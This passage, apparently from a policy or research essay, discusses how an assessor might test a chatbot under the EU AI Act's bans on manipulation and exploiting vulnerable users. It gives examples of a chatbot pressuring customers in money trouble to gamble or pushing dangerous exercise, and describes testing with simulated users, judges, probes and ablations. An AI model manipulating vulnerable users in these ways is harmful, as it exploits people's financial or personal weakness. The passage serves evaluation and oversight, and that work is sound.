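The rule also covers fewer kinds of vulnerability than the experiments do. Customers in serious money trouble might qualify because of their economic situation, but the rule does not list gullibility or dependence on a chatbot. Article 5(1)(a), which bans harmful manipulation and deception more generally, may protect gullible or dependent users. The guidelines give the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits individual vulnerabilities to encourage dangerous exercise, which would fall under point (a) even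 if the provider had not intended this.

For Article 5(1)(b), an assessor would start with the system's replies and their effects on people. A matched comparison can show whether the system puts more pressure on customers who disclose money trouble, but evidence from real people is needed to show how they respond and whether they are likely to be harmed. Probes and ablations could help show why the system singles out these customers and whether the provider could have foreseen it, though a failed probe would not be a defence if the system did exploit them.

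### Two statements

Suppose an assessor ran 600 independent conversations with simulated gamblers in financial difficulty and found no reply that encouraged gambling. In a separate check, the judge caught 95 of 100 known harmful replies. The assessor could sign this statement:

> We tested version 4.1 of the chatbot in 600 conversations, each with a different simulated user who had money trouble and was tempted to gamble. We found no reply that encouraged gambling. Allowing for replies that our judge may have missed, we are 95 percent confident that the rate for users generated in this way is below 1 percent. A linear probe for financial difficulty did no better than a classifier given only the text. We draw no conclusion from this about whether the chatbot has a user model. We did not test real people, other vulnerabilities or harm that develops over several conversations.

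No test supports the following statement, because it covers every possible encoding, user and tactic:

> The chatbot has no model of its users and cannot manipulate them.
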